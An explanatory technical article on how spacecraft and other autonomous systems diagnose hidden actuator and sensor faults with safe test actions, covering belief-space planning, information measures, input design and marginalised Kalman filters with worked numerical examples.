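# Diagnosing hidden faults through safe test actions in spacecraft and other autonomous systems

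## The problem of finding a hidden fault without causing an accident

Fault diagnosis means working out which part of a machine has gone wrong, and how, from the machine's measurements. When nobody is available to inspect a spacecraft, aircraft or robot, its onboard software may have to do this alone, and measurements from normal operation are not always enough to identify the fault. The software can then command a *test action*, a control input chosen at least partly for the information its result will give. It might fire one thruster briefly and compare the resulting motion with the motion a working thruster would produce. But a test action also moves the vehicle, so a badly chosen test near an obstacle can cause the collision that the diagnosis should have prevented.

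In *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Ragan (2025) works through a case of this kind. A spacecraft is drifting towards a comet, and both of the retro-thrusters that should slow it down have failed. The onboard data don't show this, because a thruster that hasn't been told to fire gives no thrust whether it works or not. Software that compares the measured motion with the predicted motion will find a mismatch only once the craft tries to brake. By then it may be too late, because the craft has to turn before its remaining thrusters can slow it, and turning takes time.

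Waiting is dangerous because the craft gets closer to the comet, leaving less room to avoid a collision. Testing is dangerous because whether a command is safe depends on which thrusters work, and nobody knows that yet. A command to fire two thrusters together may push a healthy craft gently sideways, but the same command sets the craft spinning if one of the two is dead. Other tests would show clearly which thrusters respond, but would also make the craft approach the comet faster.

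Engineers have ways around this problem, but each has limits. A spacecraft can enter safe mode, a minimal configuration that maintains power and communication while people on the ground diagnose the fault, but near a comet or a docking port there may be only minutes to act. It can carry spare thrusters, but these make it bigger, heavier and more expensive, as Fred Hadaegh, one of the supervisors of Ragan's project, points out in a Caltech article. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) avoids diagnosis by planning trajectories that a craft can still complete after losing one, several or all of its actuators, though the craft performs worse when nothing has failed. This works if planning starts early enough, but a craft already on a collision course needs working actuators to change course, so it has to find out which ones still work.

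### Faults, failures and the time between them

A *fault* is an abnormal change in a component, such as a dead thruster or a sensor that reads too high, and the system may survive it. A *failure* is the loss of the function. *Input design for active fault diagnosis*, a review of the field by Heirung and Mesbah (2019), makes a similar distinction and adds that a failure is generally irrecoverable. A draft of NASA's Fault Management Handbook (2012) defines a failure as "the unacceptable performance of an intended function" and a fault as its physical or logical cause. Usage is looser in practice, and Ragan often calls a dead thruster a component failure.

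The two definitions differ on whether a temporary loss of function counts as a failure. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost the use of five thrusters as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. According to NASA's investigation report, as quoted in The Space Review, the capsule could no longer move forward and so could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again. Four of them recovered. Each thruster's loss was a fault. The loss of forward motion was a failure by NASA's definition, but probably not by Heirung and Mesbah's, because it was temporary.

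The important interval for diagnosis is the one between the fault and the disaster. The NASA draft uses the term "time to criticality" for a similar interval, the time a failure's effects take to spread until they irrevocably compromise one of the system's objectives. The interval between fault and disaster can be long enough to diagnose the fault and respond. In 1992 both engines on the right wing of El Al Flight 1862 broke away, and the pilots kept the aircraft flying for almost fifteen minutes before they lost control. Heirung and Mesbah hold that a correct diagnosis in those minutes, with the right response, could have averted the crash.

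Diagnosis has four parts, and the drifting craft needs all of them. *Detection* means finding out whether anything is wrong, *isolation* means locating the fault, *identification* means determining its type, and *estimation* means determining its size. The size matters when the craft must brake, because a thruster at 20% of its strength calls for a different manoeuvre than a thruster at zero.

A fault in an actuator, a part that moves the vehicle, changes what the vehicle does, and working sensors can record the change. A sensor fault is more awkward because it changes the record itself. NASA's DART spacecraft, which in April 2005 was to manoeuvre around a satellite without help from the ground, had a GPS receiver that misstated its velocity by about 0.6 m/s, SpaceNews reported. DART's navigation data indicated that it was backing away from the satellite when it was closing in, so it took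 no effective action to avoid the collision, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Spacecraft crashed into rendezvous satellite*. The bias would have been harmless if the software designers had allowed for it, according to SpaceNews. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* records that people on the ground noticed anomalies in the navigation system during the first eight hours, but noticing anomalies is not enough to diagnose the fault behind them.

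### Passive and active diagnosis

*Passive diagnosis* infers the fault from ordinary operating data. It disturbs nothing and is the obvious choice when the data are informative. *Active diagnosis* chooses actions to reveal the fault. The standard example, which Heirung and Mesbah use, is a car travelling at constant speed on a straight road. Its motion doesn't indicate whether the brakes work, but a light tap on the pedal provides evidence whether or not the car responds.

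Besides silence, uncertainty and feedback control also make ordinary data uninformative. If the sensors are noisy or outside disturbances push the vehicle about, a small fault looks much like a normal fluctuation. Feedback control hides the symptoms of a fault by correcting the deviations it causes. If a thruster has lost a fifth of its strength, the controller fires it for longer, and the craft stays on course until a manoeuvre requires the thruster's full strength.

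Collecting more data does not always help identify a fault. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with two inputs. Under one hypothesis both inputs work fully, and under the other the second input has only half its effect. If the controller happens to use only the first input, the predicted measurements are the same under both hypotheses, so no amount of data or analysis can distinguish them. This is the strongest argument for active diagnosis, which chooses inputs that make the predictions differ. It also shows that active diagnosis is unnecessary when a fault affects the measurements without a test, as when a thruster stuck open keeps pushing the spacecraft.

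However, testing a working vehicle takes time, may disrupt its current job, and can be dangerous. Heirung and Mesbah account for this danger in their definition of a diagnosable fault. It must be possible to generate data that establish the diagnosis with the desired confidence, in finite time, *without violating any specified constraints*. The same fault can therefore be diagnosable in open space but undiagnosable three metres from a wall, if every test that would reveal it needs more than three metres.

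### The belief, and decisions made under it

To choose test actions well, a planner needs a model of what it does not know. The usual one is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a model of sequential decisions when the true state is hidden. It has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, one of which is the true one at each moment;
- a set of actions *a* that the planner can take;
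- a set of observations *o* that the sensors can return;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- observation probabilities Z(o | s′, a), the chance of reading *o* when the state has become *s′*;
- a reward R(s, a), which scores how good it is to take that action in that state.

The planner never sees *s*. It works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over everything hidden, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

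bₖ(s′) = Z(oₖ | s′, aₖ) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₖ) bₖ₋₁(s) ÷ P(oₖ | everything before it)

The sum predicts the new belief by applying the effect of the action to the old one. The factor Z then corrects that prediction by raising the probability of states that make the actual reading likely and lowering the rest. The divisor only makes the probabilities add up to one. For continuous quantities such as position, an integral replaces the sum.

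A hidden fault can be included in this scheme as part of the state. The state becomes a pair (*x*, φ), where *x* is the physical state, such as position, velocity and orientation, and φ is the fault. While *x* changes at every step, Ragan assumes that φ stays the same throughout the diagnosis. This is a reasonable simplification for a test that lasts seconds, but it fails for an intermittent fault and would fail for Starliner's thrusters over the whole approach. If φ is constant, evidence accumulates because every reading bears on the same unknown, and a hypothesis that keeps predicting badly keeps losing probability.

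The two parts of the state are hard to estimate separately. The software infers the fault from the motion, but to predict the motion it needs information about which thrusters work and which sensors are reliable. Soon-Jo Chung, who runs the laboratory where Ragan worked, calls this a "chicken and egg problem" in the Caltech article.

The solution to a POMDP is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each belief. Future readings are unknown, and a fixed list of commands could not respond to them. *Belief-space planning* searches for a policy by predicting both how the belief will change and how the vehicle will move. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, so working planners approximate. Diagnosis also requires a small change to the standard POMDP, in which the reward depends on the true state and the action. To find a fault, the planner needs a reward for making the belief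 more certain, which requires a measure of information.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) argue in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* that gathering information is part of a robot's task, not an extra goal that competes with it. A robot that is too uncertain about its own state can neither certify that it has reached its goal nor guarantee that it will stay safe. Their argument concerns uncertainty about position, but it also applies to faults, perhaps more strongly, since a craft that knows where it is still cannot guarantee that it will stop if it does not know whether it can brake.

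### A model of what can go wrong

Ragan's fault model covers a wide range of faults with two numbers per component, a loss and a bias. In slightly simplified notation, the physical state changes according to

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁) + B(xₖ₋₁) [(I − D) uₖ + d] + wₖ

and the sensors return

yₖ = (I − E) C xₖ + e + vₖ

In the first line, f gives the motion with no thrust, uₖ lists the commands to the actuators, and B converts the actuators' output into a change of motion. I is the identity matrix. D is a diagonal matrix that holds each actuator's loss, from 0 for a healthy actuator to 1 for a dead one. The vector d holds the biases, which are thrust produced regardless of the command. The second line models the sensors in the same way. C converts the physical state into the readings that healthy sensors would give, E holds the sensors' losses, and e holds their offsets. wₖ is random noise in the motion,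 and vₖ is random noise in the measurements. The fault φ is the collection (D, d, E, e).

A thruster working at a fifth of its strength has a loss of 0.8 and no bias. A thruster jammed fully open has a loss of 1 and a bias of 1, because it fires regardless of the command. DART's receiver would have an entry of about 0.6 m/s in e, with the appropriate sign.

A *fault hypothesis* is one possible combination of healthy and faulty components, and the number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components that each either work or do not allow 1,024 combinations, before counting partial losses. Ragan keeps the list finite and short. His safety simulations use 40 hypotheses at a time, and those with all-or-nothing faults allow at most three failed components at once. His list always includes the true fault, which cannot be guaranteed on a real spacecraft.

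### The drifting craft in numbers

A much smaller example shows most of the difficulty. A craft is 10 m from an obstacle and closing at 1 m/s, the same starting conditions as in one of Ragan's simulations. Its brakes are either healthy or dead, and initially each possibility has a probability of one half. A brake pulse cuts the closing speed by 0.5 m/s if the brakes are healthy and has no effect if they are dead. The craft measures the change in speed with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s.

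Suppose first that the craft coasts. Both hypotheses predict no change in speed, so every reading is equally likely under either. Even with good data, Bayes' rule therefore leaves the belief at one half until the craft hits the obstacle after ten seconds.

Now suppose that it fires one pulse and measures a drop of 0.4 m/s. That reading lies 0.1 m/s from what healthy brakes predict and 0.4 m/s from what dead ones predict. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

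exp(−0.1² ÷ (2 × 0.25²)) ÷ exp(−0.4² ÷ (2 × 0.25²)) = exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3

so the probability that the brakes are healthy rises from 50% to about 77%. This is progress, though few people would stake a spacecraft on it. A measured drop of 0.25 m/s, halfway between the two predictions, would have left the belief exactly where it started and cost the craft some of its distance.

The example raises three questions. The first is how much an action can be expected to reveal when the same reading may fit both hypotheses. The second is what it means to call a plan safe when it stops the craft under one hypothesis and wrecks it under the other. The usual answer is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of staying safe to be at least a stated level, but this leaves open whose probability is meant and over what period. The third is how a planner should combine the goals of learning about the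 fault and staying safe, given that the most revealing test may also leave the least room to recover.

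## When an action can tell one fault from another

An action gives information about a fault only if the fault hypotheses predict different measurements after it. That is, p(y | φ, u), the probability of reading *y* after input *u* if the fault is φ, must depend on φ.

The noisier the reading, the more the predictions must differ. For a single reading with normally distributed noise, a useful measure is the *separation*, which is the difference between two predictions divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The separation is zero when the drifting craft coasts. After a brake pulse it is 2, because the predictions differ by 0.5 m/s and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s. A measured drop of 0.1 m/s then raises the probability that the brakes have failed from 50% to about 77%.

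### Why ordinary operation hides faults

Idle components, noise and feedback control each hide faults by reducing the separation. Under feedback control, though, the fault still shows up in the commands. Brakes at 80% of their strength have to fire for 25% longer to reach the same speed, so software that checks the speed but not the command will miss the fault.

*Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), separates additive faults, such as a constant sensor offset, from multiplicative ones, such as a loss of strength. If the system is linear and the model is exact, the choice of input doesn't affect how well a filter can estimate an additive fault, because the software can subtract the known effect of any input. The effect of a multiplicative fault is proportional to the signal it multiplies, so test actions help mainly with multiplicative faults.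 They also help with additive faults when the model is uncertain, as it usually is on a damaged spacecraft.

A sensor fault can also produce the same readings as an actuator fault. Suppose a brake pulse seems to slow the craft by 0.25 m/s instead of 0.5. The brakes may have half their strength, or they may be healthy while the sensor reports only half of every change in speed. Both hypotheses predict the same reading after every brake pulse, so repeating the pulse would not distinguish them. Firing a different thruster that is known to be healthy would, because the sensor would report only half of the expected change if it were faulty and all of it otherwise. Software that assumes its sensors are healthy would become almost certain that the brakes were weak, and might be wrong. *Bayesian Active Sensing for Fault Estimation with Belief Space Tree Search* (2023) avoids this assumption by estimating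 sensor and actuator failures at the same time.

### How often the best decision is wrong

Choosing the most probable hypothesis gives the fewest errors. If both hypotheses start out equally probable, the drifting craft should conclude that its brakes work when the measured drop is more than 0.25 m/s. This threshold is midway between the two predictions and one standard deviation from each, so normally distributed noise pushes a reading to the wrong side about 16% of the time. Averaging the readings from two pulses reduces the noise by a factor of √2 and the error rate to about 8%. Three pulses reduce the error rate to 4%, and four to 2.3%.

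A single pulse of double length also brings the error to 2.3%, because it doubles the difference between the predictions while adding the noise of only one measurement. Separation grows in proportion to the size of the input but only with the square root of the number of readings. Doubling the input therefore helps more than doubling the number of readings, but large inputs are often dangerous.

For any number of hypotheses, the error probability of the best decision after input *u* is

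P(error | u) = 1 − ∫ max over φ of [p(y | φ, u) b(φ)] dy

where b(φ) is the belief before the test. Statisticians call this the *Bayes risk*. A planner can reduce it only by choosing a different input, since the decision rule is already the best one. Unfortunately the integral runs over every possible set of measurements, and Heirung and Mesbah note that it can be expensive to compute. Planners therefore often use a substitute.

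### Measures of information, and where they disagree

The best-known substitute is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log₂ b(φ)

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The reading of 0.1 m/s lowers it from 1 bit to 0.78. Since the reading is unknown before the test, the planner averages the entropy over all possible readings, weighted by their probabilities. The average reduction in entropy is the *information gain*. For the drifting craft, it is about 0.49 bits after one pulse and 0.72 after two.

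Another measure is the sum of squared probabilities:

G(b) = Σ b(φ)²

This measure is the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently from the belief are the same. It rises to 1 as the belief becomes certain, and it can be computed without logarithms. The reading of 0.1 m/s raises it from 0.50 to 0.64.

With more than two hypotheses, these measures can favour different tests. Suppose exactly one of a craft's four thrusters is dead, with each equally likely. A *pair test* shows with certainty which pair contains the dead thruster. A *noisy test* covers all four and points to the dead thruster 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time.

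| After the test | Pair test | Noisy test | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | |
| Entropy | 1.00 bit | 1.36 bits | Pair |
| Sum of squares | 0.50 | 0.52 | Noisy |
| Error probability | 50% | 30% | Noisy |

If the craft must act immediately, it should use the noisy test, which is more likely to identify the dead thruster. If it has time for another test, it should start with the pair test, because a second pair test that divides the thrusters differently will identify the dead one with certainty. Repeating the noisy test would leave the chance of a correct answer at 70%, because when the two readings point to different thrusters, those two are equally likely to be dead and the craft can only guess.

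Error probability has a further weakness for a planner that looks only one test ahead. If the same hypothesis would remain the most probable after every possible reading, the test cannot change the decision or reduce the average error. It therefore looks worthless, even though several such tests might together change the decision. Entropy does measure this gradual progress. However, Blackmore and Williams (2006), in *Finite Horizon Control Design for Optimal Discrimination between Several Models*, argue that a bound on the error probability has a more meaningful interpretation than information gain. That seems right for an operator who has to approve a test, since "at most a 1% chance of the wrong diagnosis" is easier to judge than a number of bits.

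It is also possible to compare the predictions directly, without a belief. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy, of a prediction *p* from a rival *q* is

D(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(y) ln [p(y) ÷ q(y)] dy

If *p* is the true prediction, this is the average amount by which a reading raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of *p*. One brake pulse gives a divergence of 2, so a typical reading multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The reading of 0.1 m/s multiplied them by only 3.3. Eriksson, Frisk and Krysander (2013) base a measure called *distinguishability* on this divergence and relate it to the ratio of fault to noise in the signals that a diagnosis program monitors. They applied it to a model of a heavy-duty diesel engine. The measure helps engineers find out before launch which faults they can tell apart with their sensors.

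### Designing the input

Statistical input design searches for the input that makes the predictions as different as possible within given limits. Blackmore and Williams, in *Finite Horizon Control Design for Optimal Model Discrimination* (2005), do this for two linear models with normally distributed noise. They replace the Bayes risk with an upper limit called the Bhattacharyya bound:

P(error) ≤ √(P₀P₁) · e^(−k)

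k = ¼ (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ (Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀) + ½ ln [ |½(Σ₀ + Σ₁)| ÷ √(|Σ₀| |Σ₁|) ]

P₀ and P₁ are the starting probabilities of the two hypotheses. μ₀ and μ₁ are the average measurements they predict over the whole test, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances, which describe the spread around those averages. For the drifting craft, *k* is 0.5 after one pulse and 1 after two. The bounds are therefore 30% and 18%, roughly twice the true errors of 16% and 8%. Blackmore and Williams acknowledge that the bound may not be tight. A loose bound matters less when the fault only weakens an actuator, because the spread is then the same under both hypotheses, so the input that minimises the bound also minimises the true error.

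The bound makes the search manageable. In a linear model, the input shifts the average measurements but doesn't change their spread, so only the first term of *k* depends on the input, and that dependence is quadratic. The planner has to separate the two average trajectories as much as the limits allow. This is a concave quadratic program, for which solvers can find the best answer in bounded time.

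In simulation, Blackmore and Williams tested the method on an aircraft whose elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, might be dead. The test lasted 20 seconds, and the elevator could move 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, either way. The best input switched between the two extremes at close to the period of one of the aircraft's natural oscillations, much as a person pushes a swing. The bound on the error probability was 0.0029 with this input, compared with 0.073 for the test that pilots often use, a push one way and then the other. The result fits older work that Heirung and Mesbah review, in which the best test signals for simple two-model problems were often sine waves.

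If the elevator works, however, the best input makes the aircraft oscillate more and more widely. Blackmore and Williams therefore required the expected pitch angle and pitch rate to be small at the end of the test under both hypotheses. This restriction raised the bound only to 0.0031, so in this case it barely weakened the test. They also built a test into a climb that the aircraft had to make anyway. Planning the climb to reveal the fault, rather than to save fuel, lowered the bound from 0.13 to 0.0053. A useful test therefore need not interrupt the mission, though it may burn more fuel.

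These restrictions apply to the *expected* state, which is a serious limitation near an obstacle. If a planner requires only that the craft's expected stopping point be no further than the obstacle's surface, it can accept a plan that stops exactly at the surface on average and hits the obstacle half the time. Even if the expected stopping point is one standard deviation short of the surface, the craft hits it 16% of the time. The climb plan also didn't restrict the aircraft's motion if the elevator was dead. The method allows such a restriction, but Blackmore and Williams warn that there may then be no input that satisfies every restriction.

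In *Optimum Input Design for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2013), Kim, Raimondo and Braatz use "semi-chance constraints", which limit both the expected state and its variance. If the state is normally distributed, the two limits together bound the probability of violating a constraint. For example, a craft expected to stop 2 m short of an obstacle, with a standard deviation of at most 1 m, has at most a 2.3% chance of hitting it. This bound applies to one moment and one hypothesis at a time, so the risk over a whole test can be higher.

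Kim and colleagues also propose a geometric measure of the difference between two predictions. They draw an ellipsoid around each average prediction, shaped by the uncertainty in that prediction, and expand both ellipsoids until they touch. The more the ellipsoids can expand before touching, the easier the faults are to tell apart. Under certain conditions, the best input lies on the edge of the permitted set. If the limits on the inputs are linear, it lies at a corner, so the planner only has to compare a finite number of inputs. Maximising the relative entropy generally offers no such shortcut. The paper does not test the theory on an example, so it gives no evidence of how much accuracy the geometric measure loses.

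### More than two hypotheses

Most of these methods compare hypotheses in pairs, but a real craft can have many possible combinations of faults. Ten components that can each be working or dead give 1,024 combinations, and more than half a million pairs to compare. The version that Blackmore and Williams published in 2006 handles any number of models, but the optimisation loses its convenient form. Solvers can still find an input that is better than similar inputs, but according to Heirung and Mesbah, finding the best input overall takes much more computation.

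A simpler approach in their review maximises the sum of the distances between all pairs of predictions. The number of inputs to compare then does not depend on the number of faults. But the sum can be large because one pair is very far apart, while another pair, which may include the true fault, remains indistinguishable. Kong and colleagues raise this objection to averaging the distances, and it applies equally to adding them.

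Many of these methods also fix the whole input sequence before the test begins, so the craft cannot use an early reading to choose a better second pulse. Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024), in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization*, instead choose each input in turn to minimise the predicted error. According to *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults via Volume-Based Costs* (2025), some existing designs for uncertain systems detect faults robustly but have no safety guarantee when they are used with a feedback controller.

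### When a fault is diagnosable

Heirung and Mesbah include the constraints in their definition of a diagnosable fault because an input that separates two faults well is useless if the craft cannot safely apply it. In the running example, suppose that each pulse and its measurement take 2 seconds, and that the craft needs 5 m to turn away if its brakes are dead. It starts 10 m from the obstacle and, if the brakes are dead, keeps approaching at 1 m/s. Two pulses would then leave it 6 m away, and a third would leave it only 4 m away. It therefore has to decide after two pulses, with an error probability of 8%. The fault is diagnosable if the mission's error limit is 10%, but not if the limit is 5%. If the craft had started 11 m away, it would have had time for a third pulse, and the fault would have been diagnosable at 5%.

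Heirung and Mesbah report that there is no agreed definition for active diagnosis. With normally distributed noise, the desired confidence has to be below 100%, because the predictions for different faults always overlap a little. An input can separate faults with certainty only when the noise has firm limits.

Kong and colleagues offer a definition that gives a number. Each hypothesis has its own filter, a program that predicts the next measurement as if that hypothesis were true. For the true fault h* and a wrong hypothesis *m*, the squared separation of their predictions at step *i* is

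dᵢ(m) = (ŷ_h*,ᵢ − ŷ_m,ᵢ)ᵀ S_m,ᵢ⁻¹ (ŷ_h*,ᵢ − ŷ_m,ᵢ)

where ŷ is a predicted measurement and S is the covariance of the prediction error that hypothesis *m* implies. The diagnosability λ is found by averaging the expected value of dᵢ(m) over a window of N steps, then taking the wrong hypothesis and the window for which this average is smallest. The definition therefore describes the worst case. If λ is zero, at least one wrong hypothesis predicts the same measurements as the true fault over some window, and Kong and colleagues call the set of hypotheses "fundamentally limited" for that sequence of inputs. For the drifting craft, λ is 0 if it coasts and about 4 if it fires a pulse at every step.

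They also prove that the probability of the true fault approaches 1 if the true fault is on the list, the filters are accurate and stable, and λ grows without limit as the window gets longer. The last condition is demanding because λ is an average per reading. In the running example, λ stays at about 4 however many pulses the craft fires, yet the error probability still falls towards zero. The conditions are therefore sufficient for a reliable diagnosis, but they may not all be necessary.

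This definition measures how well a given sequence of inputs separates the faults, regardless of where the inputs take the vehicle. It leaves out the safety limits that Heirung and Mesbah include. The craft that has time for only two pulses has a λ well above zero but still cannot diagnose the fault with a 5% error.

### Bayesian fault identification on a simulated satellite

The algorithm that Kong and colleagues built around this definition works as follows:

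1. It collects measurements over a window of N steps and calculates how well each hypothesis predicted them.
2. It rejects any hypothesis whose prediction errors are improbably large or improbably small, using a statistical test that wrongly rejects the true hypothesis about 5% of the time.
3. It updates the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses by Bayes' rule. If it has rejected all of them, it resets them to equal probabilities and continues.
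4. It names a fault once that fault's probability exceeds 95%. If none does so before the test ends, it reports that the fault is not on the list.

The active version also chooses the input. It looks one step ahead and maximises the geometric mean of the squared separations between all pairs of hypotheses, because maximising λ, which would be ideal, requires knowing the true fault. A geometric mean multiplies the separations, so it is zero if any pair is indistinguishable, and the algorithm cannot neglect a difficult pair as it could with a sum. But if no input can separate some pair, the score is zero for every input and cannot show which input best separates the other pairs. The weak brakes and the weak speed sensor would be such a pair if the craft could fire only its brakes. The model that Kong and colleagues use does not have this problem, because all its hypotheses share the same healthy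 sensors.

They first simulated two connected water tanks with possible leaks, running 500 trials for each setting. In 20% of the trials, on average, the true fault was not on the list. With longer windows, the error rate fell close to zero under active diagnosis and fell more slowly under passive diagnosis. Without the reset, wrong rejections of the true fault kept the error rate above zero, with a predicted ceiling of 4%. Without either the reset or the rejection test, the error rate settled at 20%, because the algorithm named a listed fault even when the true one was missing.

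The second simulation was of a satellite orbiting Mars that might have lost some of its turning force, or torque, about one of three axes. Passive diagnosis used the inputs of a controller that kept the satellite pointed in the right direction. It was wrong in more than 45% of trials, even with long windows. With active diagnosis, errors fell rapidly as the window grew, and diagnoses came sooner. This is good evidence that more data cannot make up for uninformative inputs. It is weaker evidence for the optimisation, because Kong and colleagues did not compare it with a simple fixed test, such as a short pulse about each axis in turn. The elevator study did make such a comparison, using the pilots' test.

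The satellite did worse when the active algorithm could use only half of the available torque, as one would expect if separation grows with the size of the input. Modest errors in the model mattered less. The results changed little when Kong and colleagues varied the fault parameters randomly by 10% and added disturbances of up to 10% of the maximum control torque. A badly damaged satellite might differ from its model by much more.

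In the one trial plotted in detail, passive diagnosis could not distinguish a healthy satellite from one with a weak first axis, while active diagnosis found the fault. The satellite turned in much the same way with both methods because the test torques were small and brief. But the algorithm limits only the torques, not the motion they cause. Near an obstacle, it would choose the most revealing input even if that input led to a collision.

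## Estimating the fault and the vehicle's motion together

To predict whether a test action will end in a collision, a planner must estimate the vehicle's position and speed as well as its fault, and an error in the fault or the motion estimate causes an error in the other. Suppose the drifting craft is closing at 1 m/s and its brakes are dead. Software that assumes the brakes work will predict that a pulse will slow the craft to 0.5 m/s, so it will overestimate the time left before impact. A wrong speed estimate can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the software's initial estimate is 1.5 m/s, it will predict that working brakes would slow the craft to 1 m/s. The dead brakes do nothing, but the sensor reads 1 m/s, which matches that prediction, so the software will diagnose the brakes as working.

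The planner therefore needs a joint belief about the motion and the fault. Software often stores this belief as a set of *particles*, sample states that each have a definite position, speed and fault. After each reading, the software gives more weight to the particles that predicted it well. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) why this works poorly when the state has many components. Few particles lie close to the true state, so a handful end up with almost all the weight, and the software needs far more particles to keep its estimates steady.

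### The marginalised filter

Ragan avoids sampling the physical state by splitting the joint belief into two factors:

bₖ(x, φ) = p(xₖ | φ, data) · P(φ | data)

Given all the commands and readings so far, the joint probability of the vehicle's motion and a fault φ is the probability of that motion if the fault is φ, multiplied by the probability of φ.

The first factor is easy to compute because, once we assume a particular fault, only the physical state and the noise are unknown. Estimating the motion is then a standard tracking problem, which a *Kalman filter* solves. The filter stores an estimate x̂ of the state and a covariance V, which describes the likely error in x̂. It predicts both, then corrects them with each reading. The result is exact if the model is linear and the noise is normally distributed. If the model is nonlinear, as it is for a spacecraft that turns as it moves, an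 *extended* Kalman filter uses a linear approximation around the current estimate.

The second factor comes from Bayes' rule, but the likelihood of the new reading under φ has to allow for every physical state the craft might be in:

p(yₖ | φ, earlier data) = ∫ p(yₖ | xₖ, φ) p(xₖ | φ, earlier data) dxₖ

Statisticians call this kind of averaging *marginalising*, which gives the *marginalised filter* its name. It needs no extra work, because each Kalman filter already computes the result when it predicts the next reading. A full update has five steps, and the software carries out the first four separately for each fault hypothesis:

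1. Predict the motion: x̂⁻ = f(x̂) + B[(I − D)u + d], with covariance V⁻ = F V Fᵀ + Q.
2. Predict the reading: ŷ = H x̂⁻ + e, with covariance S = H V⁻ Hᵀ + R, where H = (I − E)C.
3. Compute the weight: w = b(φ) · exp[−½ (y − ŷ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − ŷ)] ÷ √|2πS|.
4. Correct the motion: x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(y − ŷ) and V = (I − KH)V⁻, where K = V⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹.
5. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

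F holds the derivatives of the motion model, and Q and R are the covariances of the motion noise and the measurement noise. D, d, E and e represent the fault as losses and biases in the actuators and sensors. The gain K sets how far a reading moves the estimate. In step 3, dividing by √|2πS| stops a hypothesis from gaining probability merely because its predictions are vague.

### One update with two hypotheses

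Suppose the drifting craft's estimated speed is 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s, and its speed sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The predicted reading then has a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.25 m/s, and the gain is 0.15² ÷ 0.25² = 0.36. The craft fires one brake pulse, and the sensor reads 0.6 m/s.

| | Brakes healthy | Brakes dead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the pulse | 50% | 50% |
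| Predicted speed | 0.50 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| Reading minus prediction | +0.10 m/s | −0.40 m/s |
| Relative likelihood | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Probability after the reading | 77% | 23% |
| Corrected speed | 0.54 m/s | 0.86 m/s |

Each filter's corrected speed has a standard deviation of 0.12 m/s, but the overall uncertainty is larger because the two filters disagree. The overall variance is

0.12² + 0.77 × 0.23 × (0.86 − 0.54)² ≈ 0.033

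which gives a standard deviation of 0.18 m/s. The craft therefore knows more about its brakes than before the pulse but less about its speed, because the pulse changed the speed by an uncertain amount. Averaging the two speeds into a single estimate of 0.61 m/s would hide this. A second pulse would almost stop the craft if the brakes are healthy and leave it moving at about 0.86 m/s if they are dead.

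Running one filter per fault is an old idea. *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) applies it to gas turbine engine sensors. *Optimal Active Fault Detection in Inverter-Based Grids* (2022) uses two filters, one for a healthy power grid and one for a faulty one, and adds a small disturbance to the input to help tell the two cases apart. Ragan's contribution is to run the filters inside a planner, so that the planner can predict what each test would reveal.

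### Why a few particles mislead the search

Ragan's planner adapts *partially observable Monte Carlo planning*, or POMCP, a widely used method of belief-space planning. POMCP builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from the current belief, then repeatedly picks an action and simulates a reading. Every sequence of actions and readings leads to its own *node* in the tree. To pick an action at a node, POMCP maximises

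V̂(u) + c √(ln N ÷ n)

where V̂(u) is the average reward that followed action u in earlier simulations, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the search has tried u there. The second term makes rarely tried actions more attractive. As the simulations accumulate, the search should concentrate on promising actions and follow them further into the future.

To save time, POMCP approximates the belief at each node with particles, the simulated states that have reached the node, instead of calculating it. This works when the reward depends on the state, because the reward averaged over a few particles is noisy but unbiased. It fails when the reward measures certainty. Ragan's reward, G, is the sum of squared fault probabilities. After one visit, a node holds one particle with one fault, so the fault looks certain and the reward is 1, the maximum. If a second visit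 brings a particle with a different fault, the reward falls to 0.5.

The size of the error is easy to calculate. If a node holds n particles drawn independently from the correct belief, its average reward is

G + (1 − G) ÷ n

With one particle this equals 1 for every test, so the reward can't distinguish better tests from worse ones. Suppose one test has a true G of 0.9 and another has 0.5. After ten visits, the node for the better test scores about 0.91 on average, while a node for the worse test scores 1 on its first visit. The search therefore keeps leaving good nodes for new ones and spreads across the tree instead of going deeper. Ragan concludes that it ends up choosing actions almost at random.

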